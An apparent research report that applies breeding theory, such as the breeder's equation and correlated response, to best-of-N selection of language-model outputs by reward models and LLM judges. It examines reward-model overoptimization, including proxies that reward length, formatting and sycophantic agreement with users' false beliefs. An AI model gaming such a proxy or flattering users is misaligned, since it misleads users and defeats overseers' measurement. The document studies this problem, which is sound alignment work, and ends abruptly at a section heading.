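# What breeding theory predicts about overoptimization when model outputs are selected by a proxy

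## What are best-of-N selection and the breeder's equation?

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better outputs from a language model. The model writes N outputs for the same prompt, a scoring program rates each one, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The breeder's equation comes from quantitative genetics, the study of traits that many genes influence, such as height or milk yield. It predicts how far the average of a trait will move in one generation if a breeder lets only the best animals or plants reproduce.

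In both best-of-N selection and selective breeding, someone measures a batch of varied candidates, keeps those that score well, and hopes that the quality they care about rises along with the measurement. The measurement never exactly captures that quality. Breeders have had equations for this situation since the first half of the twentieth century, including equations for what happens to traits that nobody selected on. People who select model outputs have mostly worked out their own equations, and the two literatures seldom cite each other.

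### Selecting a model's outputs

The *target* is the quality someone wants in an output, such as correctness in an answer or faithfulness to the original in a summary. Checking the target usually takes a careful person, who cannot read 64 candidate answers to every question. Developers therefore select by a *proxy*, a score that a computer can calculate for every output. The score usually comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained on human comparisons of outputs.

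In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed paid labelers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on about 65,000 such comparisons to give any summary a numerical score. The difference between two summaries' scores estimates the log odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other. The score therefore predicts a labeler's judgment, which is only a proxy for quality. The labelers agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time, though the researchers agreed with one another no more often than that.

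Once a reward model exists, best-of-N needs no further training, only more computation when the model is used. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) drew 4, 16 or 64 answers per question from a model that could search the web. People preferred the best of 64 to the same model's unselected answers 68% of the time. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to adjust the model itself toward outputs that the same reward model scored highly, the figure was 58%. OpenAI reports in a blog post on the mathematics of best-of-N that even best-of-4 gave a significant boost.

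Developers also filter in stages, first running a test that takes little compute, then a more demanding one on the candidates that pass. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, mention GEPA, a program that rewrites a model's instructions and tries each new version on a small batch of tasks before it runs the full test. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *BrowserAgent* (2025) describes as widely adopted, a model generates many outputs per prompt, a scoring rule keeps the top ones, and developers train the model further on those. They can then repeat the cycle, called a *round*, with the new model. With this retraining, selecting text begins to resemble breeding livestock, because the new model's outputs are something like descendants of the winners.

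The answer that scores highest on the proxy can be worse on the target. In a made-up example, a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the model writes two answers. The first is "About six minutes, then into cold water." The second runs to four paragraphs with the key phrases in bold, and recommends eleven minutes, which would harden the yolk. If the reward model gives enough extra points for length and formatting, best-of-2 returns the second answer.

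The egg example is invented, but errors like these are common. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that reward models can score too highly. To measure the length error directly, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved summaries, then looked at the cases where the edits also made the summary shorter. Human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the same pattern from the earliest work to the present and attributes it partly to training data in which longer responses are overrepresented among the ones people chose. People also tend to reward answers that agree with what they already believe.

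Developers also cannot simply remove length from the score, because the longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods that weakened the link between reward and length also made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people prefer the longer response.

*Overoptimization* is selection so strong that the proxy keeps rising while the target stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could score the target as often as they liked.

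### Selecting parents

A breeder who practices truncation selection measures every animal on one trait, ranks them, and breeds only the top fraction. *Short-Term Selection Response* (Walsh, 2018) defines the *selection differential*, S, as the trait average of the selected parents minus the trait average of all the candidates. S describes a change within one generation, so the breeder can calculate it before any offspring are born. The *response*, R, is the trait average of the next generation minus that of the present one. For best-of-N, the selection differential is the average proxy score of the selected outputs minus the average proxy score of all the outputs.

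R is normally smaller than S. Some of the selected animals rank high because of good genes, others because they had better grazing or a weighing that happened to come out high, and only the genes pass to the offspring. Part of the genetic advantage may also come from particular combinations of genes that break up when the animals reproduce. Parents reliably pass on only the summed effect of single gene variants, which geneticists call the additive part.

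*Heritability* (h²) is the share of the variance in a measured trait due to additive genetic differences. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of individual values from their average. Dividing S by the standard deviation gives the selection intensity, which lets breeders compare selection across traits with different units. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, calls heritability "widely misunderstood". It applies only to one population under one set of conditions. A heritability of 0.3 for lamb weight means that additive genetic differences account for 30% of the variance in weight among those lambs, not that genes supply 30% of any particular lamb's weight.

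With these pieces the breeder's equation is short:

R = h²S

In words, the response equals the heritability times the selection differential. In an invented flock, lambs weigh 40 kg on average at six months. The farmer breeds only from lambs that averaged 50 kg at that age, so S is 10 kg. If the heritability is 0.3, the response is 0.3 × 10 = 3 kg, and the next generation should average 43 kg, which is 7 kg less than their parents averaged at the same age.

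In Walsh's example, the five best individuals in a group exceed its average by 7 units, which at a heritability of 0.3 predicts a response of 2.1. But the five did not leave equal numbers of offspring, and when Walsh weights each by its number of offspring, S drops to 4.69 and the predicted response to 1.4. The response therefore depends on how much each selected individual contributes to the next generation, as well as on which individuals are selected. The same is true when a developer retrains on some winning outputs more than others.

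The breeder's equation strictly holds only for a single generation of selection, starting from an unselected population. Walsh adds that in practice it usually works well for five to ten generations.

As long as heritability is above zero, R has the same sign as S. On this equation alone, a breeder who selects harder for heavy lambs will get heavier lambs, never lighter ones, though the gain will be smaller than S.

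### Traits that move together

Selection can backfire only when it involves a second trait. Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities rise and fall together. A negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises. A *genetic correlation* is the correlation between the heritable parts of two traits. When it isn't zero, selecting on one trait also changes the other, and breeders call that change the *correlated response*.

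American dairy cows are a standard example, with an unusually good control group. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that annual milk yield per cow rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg. Over the same period, the time cows took to conceive increased by about 30 days. Nobody was trying to breed less fertile cows, but the national program did not evaluate this aspect of fertility genetically until 2003.

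Changes in feeding or housing are unlikely to explain the decline in fertility. The University of Minnesota had kept a line of Holsteins without selection since 1964, under the same conditions as a selected line. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected cows and followed the national trends in the selected ones. Ma and colleagues also found 198 genes with known fertility functions in or near the stretches of the genome that selection had altered. In those stretches, variants that raised milk yield tended to lower fertility, more so than across the genome as a whole.

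In the terms used for models, milk yield was the score breeders selected on, and fertility was part of what they wanted that the score left out.

### Where the ideas come from

The breeding side begins with Francis Galton, who noticed in the nineteenth century that tall parents have children who are also tall, but less so. *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* (Bernardo, 2020) illustrates Galton's estimate with parents 9 cm taller than average, whose children are, on average, 6 cm taller than average. In 1918 the statistician R. A. Fisher explained this pattern by the combined effect of many genes, and separated the part of that effect that parents pass on from the part they don't.

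Jay Lush of Iowa State University turned this into a practical method for farms. He published *Animal Breeding Plans* in 1937, and Groen Kennisnet's *Animal breeding in the 20th century* credits him with urging breeders to rely on statistics and genetic information instead of an animal's looks. Textbooks also credit him with R = h²S, but Ollivier's *Jay Lush* notes that he never used the name "breeder's equation" and that the formula is not in the 1937 edition.

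Lanoy Hazel, who worked for Lush, gave the "selection index" its name, which is still used for a single score that combines several traits. The method goes back to a plant-breeding paper by Smith. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* recounts that Smith clearly distinguished the index from the "net genetic merit". The index is a weighted sum of records that a breeder can observe. The merit is the sum of the traits' heritable values weighted by their economic worth, which the breeder wants to improve but cannot observe. This is very nearly the distinction between a proxy, such as a reward model's score, and its target.

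Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the warning that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that Goodhart himself attributes this wording to a 1997 publication by Strathern. The "target" is the measure that people have begun to pursue, so it corresponds to the proxy here. The law has been a useful warning, but it doesn't quantify the effect or distinguish between a measure that becomes less informative and one that becomes actively misleading.

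Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N selection for summaries in 2020, and Nakano and colleagues used it with a web-searching model in 2021. In 2022 Gao and colleagues plotted the target against the amount of selection, which they measured by KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from that of the original model, and for best-of-N it grows only slowly with N.

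Applying equations from cattle breeding to text needs some justification. Around 1970 George Price worked out a general mathematics of selection that, in his words, "applies not only to genetical selection but to selection in general" (quoted in Frank 2012, *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*). Price's equation splits any change in an average into a part due to selection and a remainder due to whatever happens during transmission. The equation is an identity, true of any system by construction, so it applies to language models too, but it yields predictions only with further assumptions about how scores, targets and descendants relate. Those assumptions need to be checked again for language models. Hu and Tang have done some of this checking for programs that rewrite a model's instructions and keep whatever scores better. They write this selection step as a version of the breeder's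 equation, and find that the gains such programs record are larger than the gains on fresh tasks.

### Does more selection always help?

The rest of this report is about whether selecting harder by an imperfect proxy always improves the target, though more slowly than the proxy score suggests, or can make it worse.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies one of the simplest possible models, in which the measure equals the goal plus some discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, only a very weak form of Goodhart's law holds. If extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, higher scores among the top-scoring candidates go with worse results, and maximizing the measure harms the goal.

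When Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a summarizer harder and harder for high reward, labelers at first liked the summaries better. Then they liked them less, and in the end the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. In the dairy herds, by contrast, fertility fell in nearly a straight line from the start. A fixed genetic correlation predicts a straight line, up or down, so a breeding theory of overoptimization needs something else to explain a rise followed by a fall.

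*Whether or Where?* (2026) separates three questions that people often treat as one: whether the true value of best-of-N can start to fall as N grows, where it does so, and how fast. The first question matters in practice. Setting N too high wastes computing in either case, but if the true value falls, the developer also gets worse answers while the reward model's scores keep rising.

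## What in a language model plays the part of heritability?

The breeder's equation multiplies the selection differential by heritability, so applying it to a language model requires deciding what heritability would mean there. For lambs, the definition starts by splitting a measured trait into two parts. Frank writes the trait as z = g + ε, where g is the part that parents transmit and ε is everything else. Heritability is g's share of the variance in z.

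A proxy score needs a three-way split:

P = T + B + e

P is an output's proxy score, and T is its target value in the same units. B is *persistent bias*, the amount that reproducible features of the output add to its score without making it better. Such features include needless length and agreement with a user's mistake. The last term, e, is *measurement noise*, the error that doesn't repeat when someone scores the same output again. This split, the derivation that follows from it and the numerical examples are original to this report, though they use standard breeding algebra.

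Suppose a scoring program rates one answer four times and returns 7, 8, 6 and 7. The scatter among these ratings is e. If the average of 7 includes a point for bold headings, all four ratings include that point, so repeating the test won't reveal it.

Noise in the proxy score behaves like ε, the environmental effect in a breeder's measurement. Lambs don't inherit their parents' pasture, and a model can't learn the luck behind a high score because it leaves no trace in the text. A model can learn persistent bias, B, because the features that raise the score, such as long paragraphs and bold headings, are in the text. In breeding terms, B is a second heritable trait that raises the measurement. Selecting with a reward model that favors length partly selects for length, so length rises as a correlated response.

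Low heritability only makes progress slower than expected from the scores, whereas a correlated response keeps changing a trait that nobody chose to change for as long as selection continues.

Ordinary reward models have almost no measurement noise in this sense. They compute a score in one pass without random sampling, so the same text gets the same score every time, apart from rounding. Practically all of the error is therefore B. Some of B arose by chance, because labelers happened to compare certain outputs and not others, and a reward model trained on a fresh set of comparisons would make different mistakes. But a developer usually selects with one reward model, which repeats these chance errors as reliably as its more systematic ones.

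### What one step of selection delivers

Suppose that T, B and e all vary among the outputs to one prompt, and that e is unrelated to the other two. Selection raises the average of P by iσ_P, where i is the selection intensity and σ_P is the standard deviation of P. To find how much of this rise is target, take the regression of T on P. An output that scores one point above average has a target value that is, on average, cov(T,P)/var P above average. Since P contains T, cov(T,P) = var T + cov(T,B). Multiplying the slope by iσ_P, and doing the same for the other two parts, gives:

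- target gain = i(var T + cov(T,B))/σ_P
- bias gain = i(var B + cov(T,B))/σ_P
- noise gain = i·var e/σ_P

The three gains add up to iσ_P, the total rise in the proxy. The regression step assumes linear relationships, which hold if the three parts are jointly normal. Breeders make the same kind of assumption when they use R = h²S, which Walsh (2016) derives in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* from the linear regression of offspring on the average of their parents.

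Suppose var T = 1, var B = 1 and var e = 2, with no covariance between T and B. Then var P is 4 and σ_P is 2. With best-of-10, i is 1.54, and the winner's score is on average 3.08 above the mean. The target accounts for 0.77 of that, bias for 0.77, and noise for 1.54.

Scoring the winner again removes the 1.54 of noise. The remaining 1.54 looks like a real gain because it replicates, but half of it is bias.

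The table compares this case with one where all the error is noise (var B = 0, var e = 3). It also shows what happens if the developer scores each candidate many times and selects on the average score.

| Best-of-10, selecting on | Proxy rise | Target | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and noise, one score each | 3.08 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| Bias and noise, many scores averaged | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
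| Noise only, one score each | 3.08 | 0.77 | 0 | 2.31 |
| Noise only, many scores averaged | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 | 0 |

With one score per candidate, the target gain from a single choice among ten answers is 0.77 whether the error is bias or noise. Averaging repeated scores for each candidate doubles that gain when all the error is noise, but raises it by only about 40% when half of the score's repeatable variance is bias. In the second case, averaging also raises the bias by the same amount.

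Breeders gain more from averaging than developers do. In a progeny test, they estimate what a bull passes on from the mean of its offspring. Walsh gives the correlation between that mean and the bull's true breeding value (the summed effect of the genes it can transmit) as √(n/(n + a)), where n is the number of offspring and a = (4 − h²)/h². At a heritability (h²) of 0.25, a is 15, so fifteen offspring give a correlation of 0.71 and a hundred give 0.93. The correlation approaches 1 as n grows because the chance influences on each calf average out. In the first case in the table, averaging repeated scores raises the correlation between score and target from 0.50 to at most 0.71, however many times the developer repeats the scoring.

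### How much of the error repeats

Noise matters more when the proxy is an *LLM judge*, a general-purpose language model that developers prompt to grade answers. Such a model usually samples its words at random, so its verdicts vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare each pair of answers 50 times, across 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. This figure probably overstates the noise, because Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and shuffled their order between trials. Setting the judge's sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

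The better comparison here is between noise and repeatable error in the same data. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian student essays three times each and divided the variance in scores by source. Differences between essays on the same prompt accounted for 56.7%, and differences in the judges' overall harshness for 16.7%. Another 14.3% came from particular judges scoring particular essays consistently higher or lower than the other judges did. Only 7.8% came from score changes when the same judge re-scored the same essay.

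A judge's overall harshness lowers every score equally, so it can't affect which essay the judge ranks first. With harshness set aside, the repeatable disagreements (14.3%) varied nearly twice as much as the noise (7.8%). This probably still understates persistent bias, because if all 12 judges overrate long essays, the analysis counts that effect as a difference between essays, along with real quality. The judges' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56, though the human scores also contained errors. Sunkavalli notes that repeating the scoring makes a biased estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

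*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector uses, supports the same conclusion. The typical spread between its three judges on the same output was two to four times the spread of one judge over ten runs. This evidence is weaker because some of the gap between judges was a constant offset, which doesn't change which output is selected. For instance, one judge averaged 0.075 points above another on faithfulness to a source text.

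Standard reliability statistics are an unsafe estimate of heritability because they can count persistent bias as quality. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short science answers whose correct grades were known in advance and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each against a ten-item checklist. The judge marked 10.4% of missing items as present but only 0.1% of present items as missing, so nearly all its errors were in the same direction. Yet a common measure of internal consistency was almost the same for the judge's verdicts (0.522) as for error-free ones (0.523). When Zhu simulated errors at the same rates but scattered them independently, the measure fell to 0.470. The judge's real errors clustered within answers, so the measure counted them as differences between answers. Zhu concludes that isolating a judge's own contribution requires either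 correct labels or varied wordings of the judge's instructions.

On this evidence, reward-model error is mostly a problem of correlated response. Noise accounts for a real but smaller share of the error in LLM judges, and almost none in ordinary reward models.

### What counts as inheritance

Best-of-N by itself passes nothing on, because the next prompt starts from the same model as before. It produces a selection differential but no response. An answer that the model got right by luck is still right, just as a butcher who chooses the heaviest lamb gets more meat even if the weight came from good pasture. The slope cov(T,P)/var P takes the place of h² in the breeder's equation, but it describes how well the score predicts the target and involves no descendants.

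Inheritance occurs when a developer retrains the model on the selected outputs. If the new model imitated them perfectly, producing outputs with the same mix of properties, it would inherit T and B in full but not e, which was never in the text. The heritability of the proxy would then be its repeatable share, (var T + var B + 2cov(T,B))/var P, which is 0.5 in the worked example. In that example, half of the rise in the proxy would reach the next model, and half of that would be bias.

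Livestock don't work like this, because offspring inherit their parents' genes, not their appearance. In Walsh (2018), *Selection on Multiple Traits*, a breeder selects on trait x, and the selected parents are also 5 units above average on a correlated trait y, which has a heritability of 0.3. In the offspring, y could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on whether the two traits share genes, so it would be a mistake to predict a rise of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. If only a shared environment linked the traits, the offspring would gain nothing in y.

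A model that imitates text has no such filter. If the selected answers average 20 words longer than the candidates, a model that imitates them perfectly will also write answers 20 words longer, even if length did not contribute to the high scores.

In practice, retraining is imperfect and is meant to improve answers to new prompts, so the target and the bias may be inherited at different rates. A model can memorize the solution to one algebra problem without getting better at the next, while a habit of writing longer answers applies to nearly any prompt. It is therefore plausible that persistent bias is often more heritable than the target. Testing this conjecture would mean tracking both through the same retraining.

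The available evidence covers only the bias side. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies models' tendency to agree with a user's false belief. The researchers took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N chose agreement more often on those prompts and less often on the others. The same feature can thus raise the score on one prompt and lower it on another.

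Shapira and colleagues also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. It was more sycophantic afterward, as one would expect if training passes the bias on. But they compared only one model this way, and the training method was not imitation of selected outputs.

Inheritance can also occur without retraining, when a prompt carries over from one round to the next. In Hu and Tang's loops, a model rewrites its own instructions, and each round starts from an exact copy of the current best version. The main error in these loops is measurement noise from a small test set.

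### The correlation within a prompt

Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so the variances and covariances above must come from outputs to the same prompt. People who check a reward model or judge often instead pool outputs from many prompts and compute one correlation between proxy and target.

Pooling answers across prompts can make a useless proxy look good. Suppose a test set is half simple sums and half hard proofs. Every answer to the sums is right and scores about 9, every attempt at the proofs is wrong and scores about 3, and the small score differences within each prompt are random. The pooled correlation between score and correctness is nearly perfect, but selecting among the answers to any one prompt by score does not improve accuracy.

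Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, checked an LLM judge's scores against reference scores on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Each prompt had four candidate answers. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick.

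Most of the variance lay between prompts, 74% of it for the judge and 81% for the reference scores. From these figures one can work out how little of the pooled correlation is useful for selection. Agreement within prompts contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, of the 0.47. The rest is agreement about which prompts get good answers. Pooling also exaggerates how much the candidates for any one prompt differ in quality. Since the target gain is proportional to both the correlation and the spread of the target, a forecast from pooled figures would be about four times too high. (Both calculations are original here.)

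In a smaller comparison, Landesberg found that the pooled figure was higher than the within-prompt figure for all five judges, from 0.87 against 0.70 for the best judge to 0.31 against 0.23 for the worst. Two features of the main benchmark limit how far its numbers carry over. Its candidates came from several differently configured models, whereas best-of-N normally draws from one, and its judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so two-thirds of the pairs tied. In a trial with a single model, selection recovered just 2% of the possible gain, but the trial covered only 24 prompts.

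The within-prompt correlation depends on the candidate answers as well as the judge, just as heritability depends on the population. When Landesberg included a deliberately unhelpful answer among the candidates for each prompt, the judge recovered 67% of the possible gain, because bad answers are easy to reject.

Pig breeders face the pooling problem with litters. Piglets from one litter share a sow, her milk and a pen, so differences between litters reflect both genes and upbringing. A breeder can select within litters, by taking the best piglet from each, or between litters, by taking those with the highest averages. Frank shows that Price's equation splits in the same way into selection between groups and selection within them, and that any label can define the groups. If the labels are prompts, best-of-N selects only within groups, because every prompt yields exactly one winner.

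A developer who pools the outputs from all prompts and retrains on the top tenth is selecting between families as well as within them. With variances like those in Landesberg's data, the top tenth would come largely from prompts on which almost any answer scores well. The training set would contain many easy problems and few hard ones, and its high average score would be a poor measure of how well the developer had chosen among the answers to each prompt.

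### Models have no genes

A geneticist could fairly object to using the vocabulary of inheritance for language models, because they lack its mechanism. They have no chromosomes, and nothing in retraining corresponds to two parents each contributing half their genes.

The objection has little force for a single step, because the algebra doesn't involve genes. Frank connects the breeder's equation with the geneticist Alan Robertson's later result that the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between relative fitness and the transmissible part of the trait. Fitness here is each candidate's contribution to the next generation. To derive Robertson's result from Price's equation, Frank assumes only that a parent's descendants have, on average, the transmissible part g of the parent's value. In retraining, a winner's fitness is its weight in the new training set, and the transmissible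 part is whatever the model learns to reproduce.

Price's equation needs further assumptions before it can predict anything. The worked example assumes that the regressions are straight lines and that the variances have particular values. A developer can check both assumptions by scoring a sample of outputs on the proxy and on the target.

The objection is much stronger over many rounds. Frank explains that the average after one step isn't enough to calculate the next step. The calculation also requires knowing how the new population varies and how its members will relate to their descendants. Geneticists can get much of this from Mendel's rules, which specify how genes separate and recombine in each generation.

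Nobody has comparable rules for retraining. It may narrow the range of a model's outputs, or produce traits that none of the selected outputs had. Developers may also mix in new human writing, which doesn't descend from any earlier output. Frank describes an extension of Price's equation that accounts for descendants without ancestors, but it doesn't predict their traits. Until someone finds such rules, a developer who wants to apply the breeder's equation to a second round of selection has to measure the variances and covariances again on the new model's outputs.

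## How much does the target rise as N grows?

A developer who draws 16 answers per prompt may wonder whether drawing 1,000 would be worth the cost. Breeding theory gives a definite answer if proxy and target are jointly normal. This means that each follows a bell curve, and that an answer's expected target value changes in a straight line with its score. The average gain from best-of-N is then

target gain = r · σ_T · i(N)

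The *proxy-target correlation*, r, is the correlation between proxy and target among outputs to the same prompt. σ_T is the standard deviation of the target among those outputs. The selection intensity, i(N), is the average maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only i(N) depends on N, the number of outputs the developer draws.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves this result for AI agents that screen candidates with an imperfect judge, and notes that the result is the breeder's equation. This report uses an original derivation that starts instead from the breeders' formula for correlated response, which makes it clearer what goes into r.

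### From correlated response to best-of-N

When breeders select on trait x, the formula in Douglas Falconer's standard textbook predicts the change in trait y:

CR_y = i · h_x · h_y · r_A · σ_y

Here i is the selection intensity on x, r_A is the genetic correlation, and σ_y is the standard deviation of y as measured. The terms h_x and h_y are the square roots of the heritabilities of x and y. Each equals the correlation between an animal's measurement and its breeding value for that trait.

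Walsh derives the formula in three steps. Selection on x raises the average breeding value for x by i · h_x · σ_A(x), where σ_A(x) is the standard deviation of those breeding values. For each unit of that rise, the breeding value for y changes by r_A · σ_A(y)/σ_A(x). Multiplying the two gives i · h_x · r_A · σ_A(y), and σ_A(y) equals h_y · σ_y.

In best-of-N, x is the proxy and y is the target. The user receives the selected answer itself, not its offspring, so all of its target value counts. Therefore h_y is 1 and σ_y is σ_T. The repeatable part of the proxy is the target plus the persistent bias, T + B. So h_x is the square root of the repeatable share of the proxy's variance, and r_A is the correlation between T + B and T. Measurement noise multiplies that correlation by h_x, so h_x · r_A equals r, the correlation between the proxy and the target.

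In the previous section's worked example, h_x and r_A are both 0.71, so r is 0.5 and the target gain from best-of-10 is 0.5 × 1 × 1.54 = 0.77, as before. An ordinary reward model has almost no noise, so h_x is about 1 and r is about r_A.

### Intensity and KL divergence

John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an integral that a computer can evaluate to find i(N) for any N. Some analyses use the shortcut √(2 ln N), but it is accurate only for very large N. At N = 4, as Hu and Tang point out, it gives 1.67 when the true value is 1.03. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a much better formula for a pocket calculator, (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴. At N = 60,000 this formula gives 4.28, compared with 4.27 from the integral.

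Researchers usually plot best-of-N results against KL divergence, not N, to compare them with reinforcement learning results. Best-of-N is roughly like taking an answer from the top 1/N of the distribution, which would give a KL of ln N nats. OpenAI gives the exact expression as ln N − (N−1)/N nats.

| N | i(N) | KL (nats) | i(N)/√KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.29 |
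| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 1.33 |
| 60,000 | 4.27 | 10.00 | 1.35 |

The last row matches a figure from OpenAI's work on summarization and similar tasks, where reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

The last column changes by only 5% from the top row to the bottom, even though N grows 30,000-fold. The target gain is therefore close to 1.3 · r · σ_T · √KL. The theory predicts that a plot of the target against √KL will be nearly straight, and dividing its slope by 1.3 gives an estimate of r · σ_T.

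*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that if a reward is normally distributed among the original model's outputs, no method of selection or training can raise its average by more than √(2·KL) standard deviations. The last column therefore cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41. When the proxy is also the target, best-of-N achieves between 91% and 95% of the largest possible gain for its KL.

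Mroueh also shows that the KL expression is exact only under certain conditions, such as continuous scores with no ties, and is otherwise an upper limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true KL never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, however large N becomes. A model with only two equally likely answers to a prompt would behave this way, because selection could at most pick the better one every time. This doesn't affect the straight-line prediction as long as researchers plot the expression and not a measured KL, because the horizontal axis is then N on a different scale.

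### What the formula implies

Under joint normality, the target cannot rise and then fall as N grows. It keeps rising if r is positive, because i(N) keeps growing, and it falls from the second sample onward if r is negative.

Averaging over different prompts doesn't change this conclusion. A reward model can have a positive r on one prompt and a negative r on another, as Shapira and colleagues' work on sycophancy suggests. But i(N) is the same for every prompt, so the average gain is i(N) multiplied by the average of r · σ_T. The overall curve therefore either rises throughout or falls throughout. Even when it rises, drawing more answers can make the selected one worse on some prompts.

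*Whether or Where?* proves that if the error is normal and independent of the target, a bounded target with any distribution never falls as N grows, although other kinds of error can reverse this result. In practice, the target sometimes falls. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model to select answers to school-level math problems, and accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at N = 512.

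Joint normality also implies that the target's share of the proxy's rise is cov(T,P)/var P, which doesn't depend on N. If the error is uncorrelated with the target, this share is r². At r = 0.5, a quarter of the rise is improvement in the target and three-quarters is error, whether the developer draws 2 answers or 60,000. Under this theory, most of the rise is improvement in the target only if r is above 0.71.

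The gap between proxy and target widens as N grows. With r = 0.5, σ_T = 1 and unrelated error, best-of-16 raises the proxy by 3.5 and the target by 0.88, while best-of-1,000 raises them by 6.5 and 1.6. Each additional point of proxy still brings the same quarter-point of target, but a developer could mistake the wider gap for a sign that selection has started to go wrong.

Each doubling of N raises the selection intensity by less than the previous one. Going from one answer to two raises it by 0.56, from 8 to 16 by 0.34, and from 1,000 to 2,000 by about 0.19. Choosing from 12 answers gives half the gain of choosing from 1,000.

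All these gains are averages. With r = 0.5, about one in six best-of-16 winners scores lower on the target than an average candidate.

### How well the formula predicts real gains

Landesberg expresses the same relationship as a fraction of the possible gain. A perfect selector would gain σ_T · i(N), so a proxy should capture a fraction r of that gain at any N. Landesberg's LLM judge had an r of 0.27, so it should have captured 27%. It captured 21%, a shortfall Landesberg attributes to the judge's many tied scores.

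Hu and Tang tested the breeder's equation on their instruction-rewriting loops, in which a model wrote four new versions at a time. They scored every version on 600 questions, chose the best version using some of those questions, and measured its advantage on the rest. When they chose using only 16 questions, the winner's real advantage was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and various numbers of questions, they predicted that fraction with an average error of 0.064 using a normal distribution for the instructions' effects, and 0.034 using the actual distribution. These predictions are good, but the loops compared only four candidates at a time, so the results provide little evidence about what happens as N grows.

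For large N, the weakest assumption is that r stays the same among the highest-scoring answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also treats best-of-N as choosing among normal draws, but examines how much a reward model can learn from a limited set of human comparisons. In its model, the target rises with √KL only up to a ceiling that depends on the number of comparisons, beyond which the reward model provides no further information to select on.

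They tested how the ceiling grows by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selecting from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. Each reward model's best gain rose very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With noise-free comparisons, this relationship explained 97–99% of the variation between reward models. A constant r is therefore a reasonable assumption only up to some N, which is smaller for a developer with fewer comparisons.

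### A better proxy or more samples

The gain is proportional to r · i(N), so a developer can increase it by raising either factor. Raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 multiplies the gain by 1.25. Starting from N = 16, a developer who drew more answers instead would have to raise the intensity from 1.77 to 2.21, which takes about 45 answers. Starting from N = 100, the same improvement would take about 700 answers, and starting from N = 1,000, about 23,000.

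So the same improvement in the proxy has the same effect as generating roughly 3 times as many answers when N = 16, and 23 times as many when N = 1,000. Larger improvements are equivalent to far more answers. Doubling r, for example, has the same effect as going from 16 answers to nearly 3,000.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* derives a general lower limit on the number of answers a weaker judge needs to match a stronger one. Starting from N = 1,000, this limit is about 3,700, well below the 23,000 from the direct calculation, because it uses the approximation √(2 ln N). The paper also notes that the best choice depends on what each candidate costs. A developer pays once to train a better reward model, but pays for extra answers every time someone uses the system.

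Averaging a noisy judge's repeated scores also raises r. In the previous section's example, averaging raised r from 0.50 to 0.71. At the higher r, selecting from N = 10 answers raises the target about as much as selecting from 40 answers scored once each.

### Reading r from pairwise accuracy

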